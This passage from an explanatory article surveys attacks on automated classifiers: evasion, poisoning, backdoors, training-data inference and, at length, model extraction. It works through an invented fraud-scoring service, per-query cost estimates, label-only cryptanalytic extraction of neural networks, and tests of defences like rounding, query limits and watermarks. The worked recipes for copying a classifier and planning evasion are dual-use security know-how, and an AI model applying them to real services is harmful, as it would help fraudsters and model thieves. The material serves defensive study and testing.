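# Misleading automated classifiers by copying them, inferring their training data or changing what they learn

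## What a classifier is and three ways to mislead one

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to detect fraudulent payments, email providers to catch spam, and antivirus companies to catch malicious files. Some people profit when these programs give the wrong answer, and since the early 2000s researchers in adversarial machine learning have studied what such people can do. Much of that research concerns three strategies: copying a classifier's behaviour, inferring its training data, and changing what it learns.

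Of the three methods, only changing what a classifier learns produces wrong answers by itself. Copying a classifier or inferring its training data gives an attacker knowledge, which the attacker must then use to cause a wrong answer, usually by altering an input so that the classifier mislabels it.

### Training and use

Training starts from examples, each an input paired with a label, the class someone has assigned to it. The operator describes every input as a list of numbers, called features. For a payment, these might include the amount, the hour of the day and the age of the customer's account. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the security of machine learning, describes most models as functions of the features and a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that bring the function's outputs close to the labels. The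 operator then measures accuracy on examples held back from training, fixes the parameters and runs the function on new inputs.

Take an invented company that sells fraud checks to online merchants. A merchant sends 20 numbers describing a payment and gets back a precise score, at a price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, a query being one input sent to the classifier. The company trained its classifier on 100,000 labelled payments. It retrains every month on customer disputes: a payment that a customer disputes counts as fraud, and a payment that nobody disputes counts as honest. The model is logistic regression, one of the simplest in use. It multiplies each of the 20 features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

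p = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w the list of weights, w·x the sum of their products and b the constant. The score p is the model's estimate of the probability of fraud. It is 0.5 when w·x + b is 0, 0.88 when it is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. The company flags a payment as fraud if the score is 0.5 or above, so the classifier's answer changes where w·x + b = 0. The inputs that satisfy this equation form the decision boundary, here a flat surface in a 20-dimensional space. If the company flagged only payments scoring 0.9 or above, the boundary would move to where w·x + b is about 2.2, without changing direction.

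Training minimises a quantity called the training objective. For logistic regression, this is usually the average penalty over all the training payments. If a payment's score is p, its penalty is −ln p if it is fraudulent and −ln(1 − p) if it is honest. A fraudulent payment that scores 0.88 gets a penalty of 0.13, while one that scores 0.05 gets 3.0, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The training program adjusts the 21 parameters (20 weights and the constant) until the average over all 100,000 payments stops falling.

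The operator wants a function that flags fraud and passes honest payments, including kinds of payment that no one has labelled yet. This is the target function, and training only approximates it. In the example, some of the company's labels are also wrong, because some customers dispute payments they made themselves and others fail to notice a theft.

Papernot and colleagues explain that the standard guarantees for machine learning assume that a model's inputs in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Most attacks deliberately break that assumption, either during training or afterwards. The guarantees also cover only the average error. Suppose that ten in every 100,000 payments share an unusual combination of features and that the classifier gets all ten wrong. Its accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point, which hardly anyone reading a test report would notice,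 but a fraudster who discovers the combination can give every payment those features.

### What each strategy achieves

The formula shows where a wrong answer can come from. The score depends on the features x and on the parameters w and b, so anyone who wants a different score has to change one or the other. (An intruder in the company's computers could also overwrite the answer after the classifier has produced it, but that is a break-in of the ordinary kind.)

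Suppose that the amount, counted in hundreds of dollars, has a weight of 0.3, and that a fraudulent payment of $900 has a sum of 2.0 and a score of 0.88. If the fraudster cuts the payment to $200, the sum falls by 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, the score drops to 0.48 and the payment passes. Researchers call an input deliberately altered in this way an adversarial example, and the attack evasion. Suppose instead that the payment stays at $900, but the fraudster has disputed enough small, honest payments to pull the weight on the amount down to 0.05 at the next retraining, with the other parameters unchanged. The sum falls by 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, the score drops to 0.44 and the full $900 goes through. This attack is called poisoning, which means tampering with training data, labels or feedback so that the classifier learns a different function. The training program still works as designed, minimising its objective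 on the data it receives.

Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a rule that makes the classifier err only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs the classifier receives in use, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2.

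Copying does not change the target classifier. The attacker sends it queries, records the answers and uses them to train a surrogate, which is the attacker's own model that imitates the target. An attacker can also infer the training data without changing the classifier. In membership inference, the attacker decides whether a given record was in the training data, and in model inversion, the attacker reconstructs features of that data from the model's outputs or parameters.

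Either kind of knowledge can be an attacker's only goal. A rival who copies the payment classifier no longer pays for queries and never has to collect 100,000 labelled payments. Vassilev and colleagues point out that merely learning that a person was in the data from a medical study of patients with a rare disease has implications for that person's privacy.

An attacker may also use this knowledge to prepare another attack, and Vassilev and colleagues regard copying as more often a step toward another attack than an end in itself. The fraudster can test altered payments on a surrogate in private and send the company only the one that worked. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. Knowing the training data helps too, because a surrogate trained on the same or similar records is more likely to resemble the target. Poisoning can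 also help an attacker infer facts about the training data. An attacker who wants to know how common a sensitive attribute is among the training records can plant records that have it, which makes differences in how common it is easier to detect from outside.

An attacker can mislead a classifier without any of this preparation. US federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. He changed the input, and Vassilev and colleagues' account of the case doesn't mention a surrogate or any knowledge of the training data. An operator who blocks copying is therefore still vulnerable to other methods of evasion.

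The word "imitation" causes some confusion in this literature, because a surrogate imitates the classifier, while an altered input may imitate a harmless one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, call the second kind mimicry. They altered images of a handwritten 3 until a classifier took them for a 7. When they searched only for a lower score, the finished images weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier still reliably misread them. When the search also rewarded similarity to real 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. An input can therefore pass as harmless without looking harmless. Mimicry required extra changes to the input against a simple linear classifier, but it helped a great deal against neural networks, whose scores are nearly flat far from the decision boundary, leaving the search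 no slope to follow.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by stage (training or deployment), the attacker's objective, the capabilities required and what the attacker knows. The objectives follow the usual division in computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the answers the attacker wants, an attack on availability degrades the system for everyone, and an attack on privacy leaks information about the model or its data. The main entries for classifiers and other predictive systems correspond to the strategies as follows.

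| What the attacker does | NIST name | Objective | Capability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the input | Evasion | Integrity | Control of inputs in use, or query access |
| Copies the classifier | Model extraction | Privacy | Query access |
| Infers the training data | Membership inference, reconstruction, property inference | Privacy | Query access |
| Changes what the classifier learns | Data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning | Integrity or availability | Control of training data, source code or the model itself |

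NIST lists model extraction under privacy, even though the leaked secret belongs to a company rather than a person, because its taxonomy uses "privacy" to cover the confidentiality of models as well as data. It lists model inversion under reconstruction. It also treats lack of control over labels as a separate condition. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker can submit training examples but someone else labels them, as when antivirus firms label files that strangers upload.

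In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object that the NIST scheme lists the same technique several times because it sorts attacks by objective. Model poisoning alone has three identifiers. Their own list sorts eleven attack types by technical method. The objection is fair for a practitioner drawing up a list of tests, who would otherwise plan the same test more than once. The NIST names are still more useful for comparing reports, since even the Japanese guide maps its list onto them. The March 2025 edition of the NIST report, by Vassilev and colleagues, was still current in December 2026. NIST has announced a correction to page x, which contains the index of attacks on predictive systems, so anyone who copies identifiers from that page should check them against the body of the document.

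### Early history

Spam made these questions practical. At a conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could discover which words to add to a message so that another filter would pass it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the contest as a game in which the spammer loses something for every feature changed and gains if the message gets through. The best disguise is the one that gets the message through with the smallest loss, and a rational spammer uses it only if that loss is less than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues computed this disguise against naive Bayes, a filter that adds up the evidence from individual words, and then built a filter that anticipated it. Both players in their game know everything about each other, which they conceded was unlikely in practice. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek,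 2005) dropped this assumption. Its attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can learn more only by submitting messages and seeing how the filter labels them. Against a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker can get as close as desired to the best disguise with a manageable number of queries. With yes-or-no features, even finding out whether a given feature matters can be computationally intractable. If all changes count equally, however, the attacker can always find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one. Deceiving a classifier can thus be much easier than copying it in full. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Marco Barreno and colleagues, 2006) set out a general taxonomy that separated attacks on training from attacks that only probe a finished classifier. The first known poisoning attack, against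 software that generated signatures for computer worms, dates from the same year.

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to attack several of the more complicated classifiers that many researchers still hoped would resist. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the features in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Their main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, described by counts of keywords in the file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. When the detector was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear model. An attacker who had no access to the detector's parameters, and trained a surrogate on only 100 files labelled by the detector, did only slightly worse. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently searched for the smallest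 change to an image that would make a deep neural network assign it to a chosen class. The changes were hardly perceptible, and many of the altered images also fooled other networks. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". Deep networks were then setting records in image recognition, and research on attacks grew quickly afterwards.

### What the attacker knows and spends

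The spammer of 2004 knew the whole filter, while the one of 2005 could see only which messages it marked as spam. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker achieved it. Biggio and colleagues list what an attacker may have: some or all of the training data, the features, the type of model, the trained parameters, and the classifier's outputs for inputs the attacker chooses.

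White-box access means knowing the model's internal parameters, which in the example are the 20 weights and the constant. NIST's definition requires more, including knowledge of the training data. Few outsiders have such access, but testing under white-box conditions shows how the classifier performs in the worst case, and a defence that works under those conditions does not depend on secrecy. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access is NIST's term for the wide range in between, which includes an attacker who knows that the model is logistic regression but not its weights, or who has a collection of similar payments from another source.

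Black-box attackers differ in what output they receive from the classifier. With a precise score p, an attacker can invert the logistic formula to get the exact sum, w·x + b = ln(p / (1 − p)). A label shows only which side of the boundary the input is on. In the example, a merchant with a paid account receives scores. A shopper who learns only whether the shop accepted the payment has label-only access, and NIST calls evasion under that condition "decision-based".

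The merchant also knows the features because it supplied them. Many fraud systems instead compute features from raw payments and from a customer history that outsiders can't read. Lowd and Meek assumed that their attacker could send any combination of feature values, which they called an idealization. A test that gives the tester the feature values represents what a dishonest merchant can do fairly well, but overstates what a shopper can do.

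An attacker's effort is usually measured in queries. Vassilev and colleagues call the number of queries the main difficulty in black-box evasion and say that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. In the example, 1,000 queries cost 50 cents and a million cost $500, so the price will deter few attackers. The number of queries the company tolerates before it investigates an account probably matters more. Computing time matters most in data inference, where one well-known method of membership inference trains thousands of models for comparison. Altering the input can also reduce what the attacker gains. Lowd and Meek observe that a credit-card fraudster who forgoes certain purchases is harder to detect but also earns less. The fraudster who cut a payment from $900 to $200 evaded the classifier but gave up $700, so the classifier still prevented most of the loss.

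The natural measure of poisoning is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. One per cent of the original 100,000 payments is 1,000 payments. Somebody has to make each of them, and dispute it if it is to count as fraud. The same 1,000 payments can be a much larger share of a monthly update if the company trains only on recent payments, because there are fewer honest ones. Kiribuchi and colleagues include continuous or periodic retraining on operational data in their general model of an AI system, so the invented company's monthly retraining is not unusual.

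## Measuring how cheaply a classifier can be copied

A merchant who pays the invented fraud company $0.50 per 1,000 queries can copy its classifier exactly for about one cent. The copy costs so little because the model is simple and the company returns precise scores. If the company returned only labels, a close copy would cost roughly 20 to 50 cents. At the same rate per query, recovering the parameters of even a small deep neural network from labels alone would cost millions of dollars. To measure the cost of copying a real service's classifier, a tester has to decide what counts as a copy, pick a method that suits the service's output, count the queries, and compare the copy with the original on inputs the attack did not use.

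### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two goals. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. The goals conflict whenever the target makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. Suppose the target and the copy each label 95% of payments correctly. If they err on the same payments, they agree on every payment, but if they err on different ones, they agree on only 90%.

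A rival who wants to sell fraud checks needs an accurate copy, while a fraudster looking for payments that the company wrongly passes needs fidelity to the original, though perhaps not much. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) mentions an attack on neural networks from concurrent work that aimed for only about 80% agreement, which was enough for altered inputs to fool the original. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020), a post on the cleverhans blog about Jagielski and colleagues' paper, argues that an attacker has to settle such details before designing the attack. A tester has to settle them in advance too.

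The most demanding goal is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same answer as the original on every possible input. The two can still have different parameters. In many neural networks, doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions with any number of queries. When researchers write of "exact" extraction, they mean recovering the parameters except for differences of this kind.

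Jagielski and colleagues also prove that functional equivalence can be infeasible to achieve. They construct small networks whose output is zero except in a tiny region that an attacker can find only by trying inputs one by one. If each input feature takes 256 values, as a pixel does, a network only 12 units wide can require on the order of 256⁴ queries, or about 4 billion. They also show that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who can read all the weights of both. A tester therefore has no practical way to confirm that an arbitrary copy is perfect, and can only measure how often it agrees with the original on a sample of inputs.

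Measured agreement between a copy and the original can depend heavily on the inputs used to compare them. Tramèr and colleagues use two samples, one of held-out records that resemble the training data and one of random points spread evenly over the whole range of the features. They found 10,000 random points enough for a stable estimate. One of their copies of a spam classifier agreed with the original on every random input but on only 87.2% of real emails. A copy of a classifier trained on a survey about steak agreed more often on real records (92.5%) than on random ones (86.4%). Real inputs cluster in a few regions of the feature space, so a copy can be wrong there and right nearly everywhere else, or the reverse.

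Overall agreement on realistic inputs can also be misleading when one class is rare. If the fraud company flags 1% of payments, a useless "copy" that passes everything agrees with it on 99% of them. The tester should report agreement separately for flagged and passed payments. Even a copy that matches on all 10,000 test inputs may differ on up to about 0.03% of the population they came from, at 95% confidence.

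### Solving for the parameters

Each score that a merchant converts back into the sum w·x + b gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, provided that no equation follows from the others. For 20 features, the 21 queries cost 1.05 cents in total.

The arithmetic is simplest if the merchant can send a payment whose features are all zero. If the score is 0.1545, the sum is ln(0.1545 / 0.8455) = −1.7, which is the constant b. The merchant then sets the amount to 1 (one hundred dollars), leaves the other features at zero and gets a score of 0.1978, for a sum of −1.4. The difference between the two sums, 0.3, is the weight on the amount. The merchant can find the other nineteen weights in the same way, with one query each.

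The zeros are only for convenience, and 21 ordinary payments will normally work just as well. A merchant who has already sent that many for honest reasons has all the equations needed. The cost of copying doesn't depend on how much the company spent on training. The company collected 100,000 labelled payments, but its model still has only 21 parameters. If the company retrains the model every month, the copyist only has to spend another cent each month.

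Tramèr and colleagues tried this in 2016 on logistic regression models trained on public data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. On Amazon, a classifier for handwritten digits with 64 features and 10 classes had 10 × 65 = 650 parameters, and they copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for 7 cents. A model that predicted income took 1,485 queries. Amazon sorted numerical features into ranges before classifying, so the attackers first had to locate the edges of those ranges by finding where the output jumped, which raised the price to 15 cents.

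An attacker can't solve directly for the parameters of a neural network, and instead fits a network of the same shape to the scores the target returns. This fitting can get stuck on a poor answer, so having more equations than unknowns helps. For networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units, Tramèr and colleagues needed 5,410 queries on average to exceed 99.9% agreement with the target, and ten times as many to match it on all tested inputs.

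### Following the branches of a decision tree

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether the amount exceeds $400, until the input reaches an end point called a leaf. Every input that reaches a given leaf gets the same class and score. The score therefore gives no equation to solve, but it can identify the leaf that the input reached.

Suppose a $100 payment scores 0.13 and an otherwise identical $1,000 payment scores 0.71. The payments have reached different leaves, so the tree must have a threshold for the amount somewhere between them. The attacker can narrow this down by trying $550, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Repeating this for every feature reveals all the conditions for reaching the first leaf. Each change of score also supplies an input that reaches a new leaf, and the attacker repeats the search from there. Tramèr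 and colleagues call this method path-finding.

The method can miss branches when different leaves return the same class and score. The steak-survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of class and score, so the search missed many branches and the copy agreed with the original on only 86.4% of random inputs. An attacker could avoid this problem by exploiting how BigML handled missing values. If a query left out a feature, the service stopped at the first test that needed it and returned the result for that point in the tree. An attacker could therefore start with an empty query, find out which feature the first test used, and uncover the tree from the top down. With incomplete queries, the steak-survey copy reached 100% agreement after 4,013 queries. Incomplete queries also reduced the number needed to copy a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves from 1,722 to 1,150, and a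 large tree trained on tax records from 101,057 to 29,609. Anyone testing a tree-based service should therefore check whether any feature is optional.

### Copying from labels alone

Hiding the scores increases the number of queries needed to copy a classifier, but a linear classifier still takes few. Starting from one flagged payment, the attacker changes a single feature until the label flips, then locates the flip by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Twenty halvings narrow the interval about a millionfold. If the amount has to fall by 4 units to flip the label and another feature, changed on its own, has to fall by 8, the weight on the amount is twice as large. Doubling w and b together changes the scores but not the labels, so the labels determine the weights only up to a common factor. A fraudster who cares only about which payments pass doesn't need to know that factor.

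Lowd and Meek's method uses only the classifier's yes-or-no labels. Tramèr and colleagues found that it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations based on the classifier's scores. A gap of that size is plausible because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while a score with 16 significant digits, which Amazon returned, can carry about 53 bits.

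Retraining is cheaper if the attacker can tolerate small errors. The attacker trains a surrogate on a first batch of labelled queries, chooses the next batch near the surrogate's decision boundary, where its predictions are least certain, and trains again. Surrogates trained this way matched linear targets on more than 99% of tested inputs, using 827 queries on average. Scaling down to the fraud company's 21 parameters gives an estimate of about 420 queries and 21 cents for retraining, compared with about 1,050 queries and 53 cents for the line searches.

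With more than two classes, the attacker needed 26,000 queries on average to exceed 99.9% agreement, about 100 times as many as with scores. Networks with 20 hidden units were even harder to copy: after 108,200 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.2% of realistic inputs and 98.2% of random ones. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying with that many queries would save money compared with paying for the service. They did not test decision trees without scores.

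### Learned copies of large networks

Attackers copy image classifiers by training a surrogate on the target's answers to a large collection of inputs, rather than by solving for what can be millions of parameters. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) showed that the inputs need not resemble the target's training data. Random images from another source produced a surrogate that performed well, even when its architecture differed from the target's. They estimated that a reasonable copy of an image analysis service could cost as little as $30. The method is still in standard use, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two test attacks.

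The $30 figure depends on favourable conditions, which *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) lists. The service returns a probability for every class, and the attacker starts from a large public network already trained on images and draws queries from ImageNet, a huge public collection of photographs. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the 2019 paper found that the attack worked well provided that both the target and the surrogate were built on pre-trained networks. Much of the copy's skill thus comes from the public network, and the queries adapt it to the task. For payments described by 20 private features, there may be no public model or data to start from. Attackers can generate artificial inputs instead, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that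 such methods need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

Jagielski and colleagues applied a learned attack to a classifier that its owner had trained on a billion proprietary images, using part of a public set of 1.3 million images as queries. Their method needed one-sixteenth as many queries as earlier methods. They still concluded that learning is poorly suited to making high-fidelity copies. One of their arguments draws on a theorem about deep networks with random weights. Ordinary training, which learns from noisy averages over the data, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the depth of such a network. Trained networks are not random, so the theorem does not establish how many queries it would take to copy any particular service.

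In *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), which tests the copying of classifiers for networks of linked records, the fidelity of one family of attacks rose quickly up to about half the reference budget and then levelled off. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues combined learning from labels with weights extracted using privileged access to the target's internals. Their copies of two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs, though they did better than copies that learned from labels alone. The same approach reached 99% or more on small artificial targets. Biswas and colleagues add that high agreement does not show that an attacker has recovered the parameters, since quite different networks can give the same labels.

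### Exact extraction through bends in the boundary

Cryptographers have tried to recover the parameters themselves. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated a network like a cipher whose weights are the secret key, and assumed that the attacker sees raw numerical outputs. Later work uses only labels. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

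As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, the network is a linear function and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends where a unit switches. To find a bend, the attacker takes two inputs with different labels, repeatedly halves the distance between them to get close to the boundary, and then follows the boundary until its direction changes. That point lies on both the decision boundary and the surface where some unit switches. The attacker then uses many small line searches to measure the boundary's direction on both sides of each bend.

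Because one bend does not determine a unit's weights, the attacker collects thousands of bends and groups those caused by the same unit. Each group determines its unit's weights up to their sign, which determines the side of the surface on which the unit is active. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its effect on any input and recover the second layer the same way, and so on through the network.

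In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented at Eurocrypt in 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) argued that a deep neural network can be copied from its output labels alone in polynomial time. The time needed would then grow as a fixed power of the number of units and layers. An earlier label-only attack took exponential time, which soon becomes impractical as networks grow.

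In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the premise that an attacker can find bends for every unit with a manageable number of queries. In the trained networks they examined, some units stayed active under all or nearly all queries. A unit that never switches causes no bend, but its weights affect every later layer, and leaving it out introduces errors that stop the attack. They found that the number of queries needed to make such a unit switch grows exponentially with network depth. They propose cross-layer extraction, which infers the effect of these units from the bends that units in the next layer cause. The resulting copy matches the target as long as these units stay active.

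The objection to the theorem is sound, because the polynomial bound depends on units switching reasonably often and training does not guarantee that. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When the same three researchers later attacked four trained networks with four or six hidden layers, they found no always-active units in any of them.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, point out that the Eurocrypt demonstration also left out the time needed to group the bends. They estimate that grouping 2,000 bends takes 847 hours by the original method, while their own method took about a minute.

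### The first complete attack on trained networks

Carlini and colleagues eventually ran every step from labels alone, but on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers, whose weights they had set at right angles to one another. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presented the first complete attack on trained deep networks. Its main advance is in recovering the sign of each unit. A unit affects the direction of the boundary only on the side where it is active, so its weights tend to line up more strongly with the boundary there. Checking this requires no new queries. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, 50 bends per unit gave the right sign for 506 of 510 units. The older method got 337 right from the same bends, even with access to the network's internals.

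Ito and colleagues ran the complete attack on smaller networks. They trained four on images of digits or clothing, each with 784 inputs, 10 classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 units. They recovered every unit except those that were never or rarely active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.48% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

Copying the networks with four hidden layers took about 2^32.3 queries, or 5.3 billion, and copying those with six took 2^36.6, or 106 billion. At the fraud company's price, that is $2.7 million and $53 million. The smaller network has about 13,500 parameters, so copying it took nearly 400,000 queries per parameter, compared with one per parameter for the logistic model. Almost all the queries go toward collecting bends, at roughly 265,000 queries per bend, and the deeper networks needed 400,000 bends instead of 20,000. Copying the smaller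 network would also take 17 years if the 5.3 billion queries were sent one after another at the tenth of a second per query that Tramèr and colleagues measured on Amazon. At 1,000 queries a second it would take two months, and the fraud company would have retrained its model in the meantime.

Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units, that the target is a fully connected ReLU network, that it computes with high precision, and that it accepts any real numbers as inputs. Many services would break the last condition even if nobody designed them to resist copying. The line searches depend on minute changes to the input, which aren't possible with a payment service that accepts only whole cents or an image service that accepts only 256 levels of brightness. The agreement figures also come from tests on random noise, so they don't measure how often the copies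 would agree with the originals on actual pictures of digits or clothes.

Other work in 2026 has relaxed some of these conditions. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Chen and colleagues recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small and old convolutional network, from labels alone with about 2.1 billion queries and 12.65 hours of running time. The queries would cost about $1 million at the example's price. An earlier attack that used raw outputs needed about a thirteenth as many. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to know the design of the convolutional layers. The zeros in a recovered set of weights show which pixels affect a unit, and their pattern reveals the size of the kernel and how far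 it moves at each step. The method recovered the architecture of every network tested, with only a few extra queries. It builds on the existing attacks, though, so an attacker still has to pay for the queries they require.

| Target | Output | Queries | Cost at $0.50 per 1,000 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 features (the example) | Scores | 21 | $0.01 | Exact |
| Logistic regression, average of several (Tramèr and colleagues) | Labels | 827 | $0.41 | Over 99% |
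| Decision tree, 26 leaves (Tramèr and colleagues) | Scores, incomplete queries | 1,150 | $0.58 | 100% of tested inputs |
| Network with 20 hidden units (Tramèr and colleagues) | Scores | 5,410 | $2.71 | Over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden units (Tramèr and colleagues) | Labels | 108,200 | $54 | 99.2% realistic, 98.2% random |
| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 (Chen and colleagues) | Labels | 2.1 billion | $1.0 million | Parameters of these layers only |
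| Four hidden layers of 16 units (Ito and colleagues) | Labels | 5.3 billion | $2.7 million | 98.5% and 100%, random |
| Six hidden layers of 16 units (Ito and colleagues) | Labels | 106 billion | $53 million | 99.9% and 99.7%, random |

The rows show orders of magnitude and do not rank the methods. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) does not rank copying methods across papers because the studies differ simultaneously in the precision of the outputs, the attacker's data and the surrogate's design. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, to show how much each further query adds, and stating what counts as a query. A single request to a service may trigger many evaluations of the model, as happens when the service also explains its answers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) likewise says that a fidelity figure is inseparable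 from its query budget, which was 500 in its own tests.

The upper rows matter most for a fraud or spam filter. The last three rows cover recovering the target's parameters, and an attacker who only wants to predict its answers can usually stop far earlier.

### Testing the defences

Operators can make outputs less precise or withhold them, limit queries, watch for suspicious ones, or mark the model so that they can recognise a copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful as a critical challenge for existing defences. Testing a defence means switching it on, letting the attacker adapt to it, and again plotting the copy's agreement with the original against the number of queries. If the new curve lies close to the old one, the defence has failed, even if it disrupted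 the original attack.

Rounding illustrates why the attacker must be allowed to adapt. Suppose the fraud company rounds its scores to two decimals. The scores of 0.1545 and 0.1978 become 0.15 and 0.20, and the merchant calculates a weight of 0.35 on the amount instead of 0.30. If the merchant raises the amount by 10 units instead of 1, the new score rounds to 0.79 and the calculated weight is 0.306. This reduces the error from 16% to 2% with no extra queries. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on equation solving. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than retraining from labels. Rounding protected decision trees more, because the attack tells leaves apart by their scores and rounding makes more of those scores identical. For most of the classification trees, rounding to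 three or four decimals severely weakened the attack.

Withholding scores altogether multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by about 50 to 100, but copying a linear model still costs less than a dollar. It also stops honest merchants from choosing their own threshold. The tester should check that scores don't leak in another form. If the company replaced them with "pass", "review" and "block", with cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.9, a merchant who knew the cut-offs could locate both boundaries. The sum w·x + b differs by 2.2 between them, so the merchant could work out the common factor in w and b, which can't be determined from labels alone, and then calculate every score.

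Differential privacy guarantees that one record can change a training run's result only slightly. This protects the training data but does not prevent someone from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training program that ignores its data and sets all weights to zero. The program is perfectly private, but anyone can copy the resulting model with d + 1 queries.

A query limit works only if it allows fewer queries than the attack needs and more than customers need. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would do nothing against the 21-query attack and would delay a label-only copy of the same model by about a day. It would stretch the 108,200-query attack to more than three months, by which time the fraud company would have retrained three times. It would make an attack that needs 5.3 billion queries impractical. But attackers can open more accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation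 Sampling* (2026), which is mainly about copying language models, treats copying spread over many accounts as the modern form of the threat. The tester should therefore count queries across all the accounts an attacker could plausibly obtain. The limit has failed if those accounts together allow enough queries to reach the chosen level of agreement before the next retraining.

Monitoring covers the pattern of queries as well as their number. *PRADA* (2018), an early example, measures the distances between one customer's queries and raises an alarm when their distribution departs from the bell curve typical of ordinary use. This works well against attacks that generate artificial inputs or move in small steps along a decision boundary. Attacks that use natural images, as in Knockoff Nets, are much harder to detect this way, and harder still if the attacker divides the queries among several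 accounts. In the fraud example, detection is hopeless in principle, because 21 genuine payments are enough to copy the classifier and the merchant has good reason to send them. A test should record how faithful the copy already was when the alarm went off, and how often honest customers trigger the alarm. An alarm raised after the copy has reached 99% agreement is too late, even if the operator counts it as a detection.

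A watermark helps an operator detect copying but doesn't prevent it. The operator trains the model to give unusual answers on a few secret inputs, and later checks whether a suspect model gives them too. A surrogate may not inherit the mark, because it learns from the queries its owner sent, and these may never come near the secret inputs. A logistic model with 21 parameters is too simple to learn a set of unusual answers anyway. To test a watermark, the operator can make copies by several methods and check that the mark appears in them, since otherwise it will miss thefts. It can also check that the mark is absent from models other people trained independently, to avoid accusing innocent competitors. Even a mark that passes both checks is useful only when the operator can query the suspect model. The operator can do this if a rival sells a copied service to customers, but not if a fraudster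 keeps the surrogate on a private computer and uses it only to try out payments before sending them.

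## Testing whether a copy can be used to fool the original

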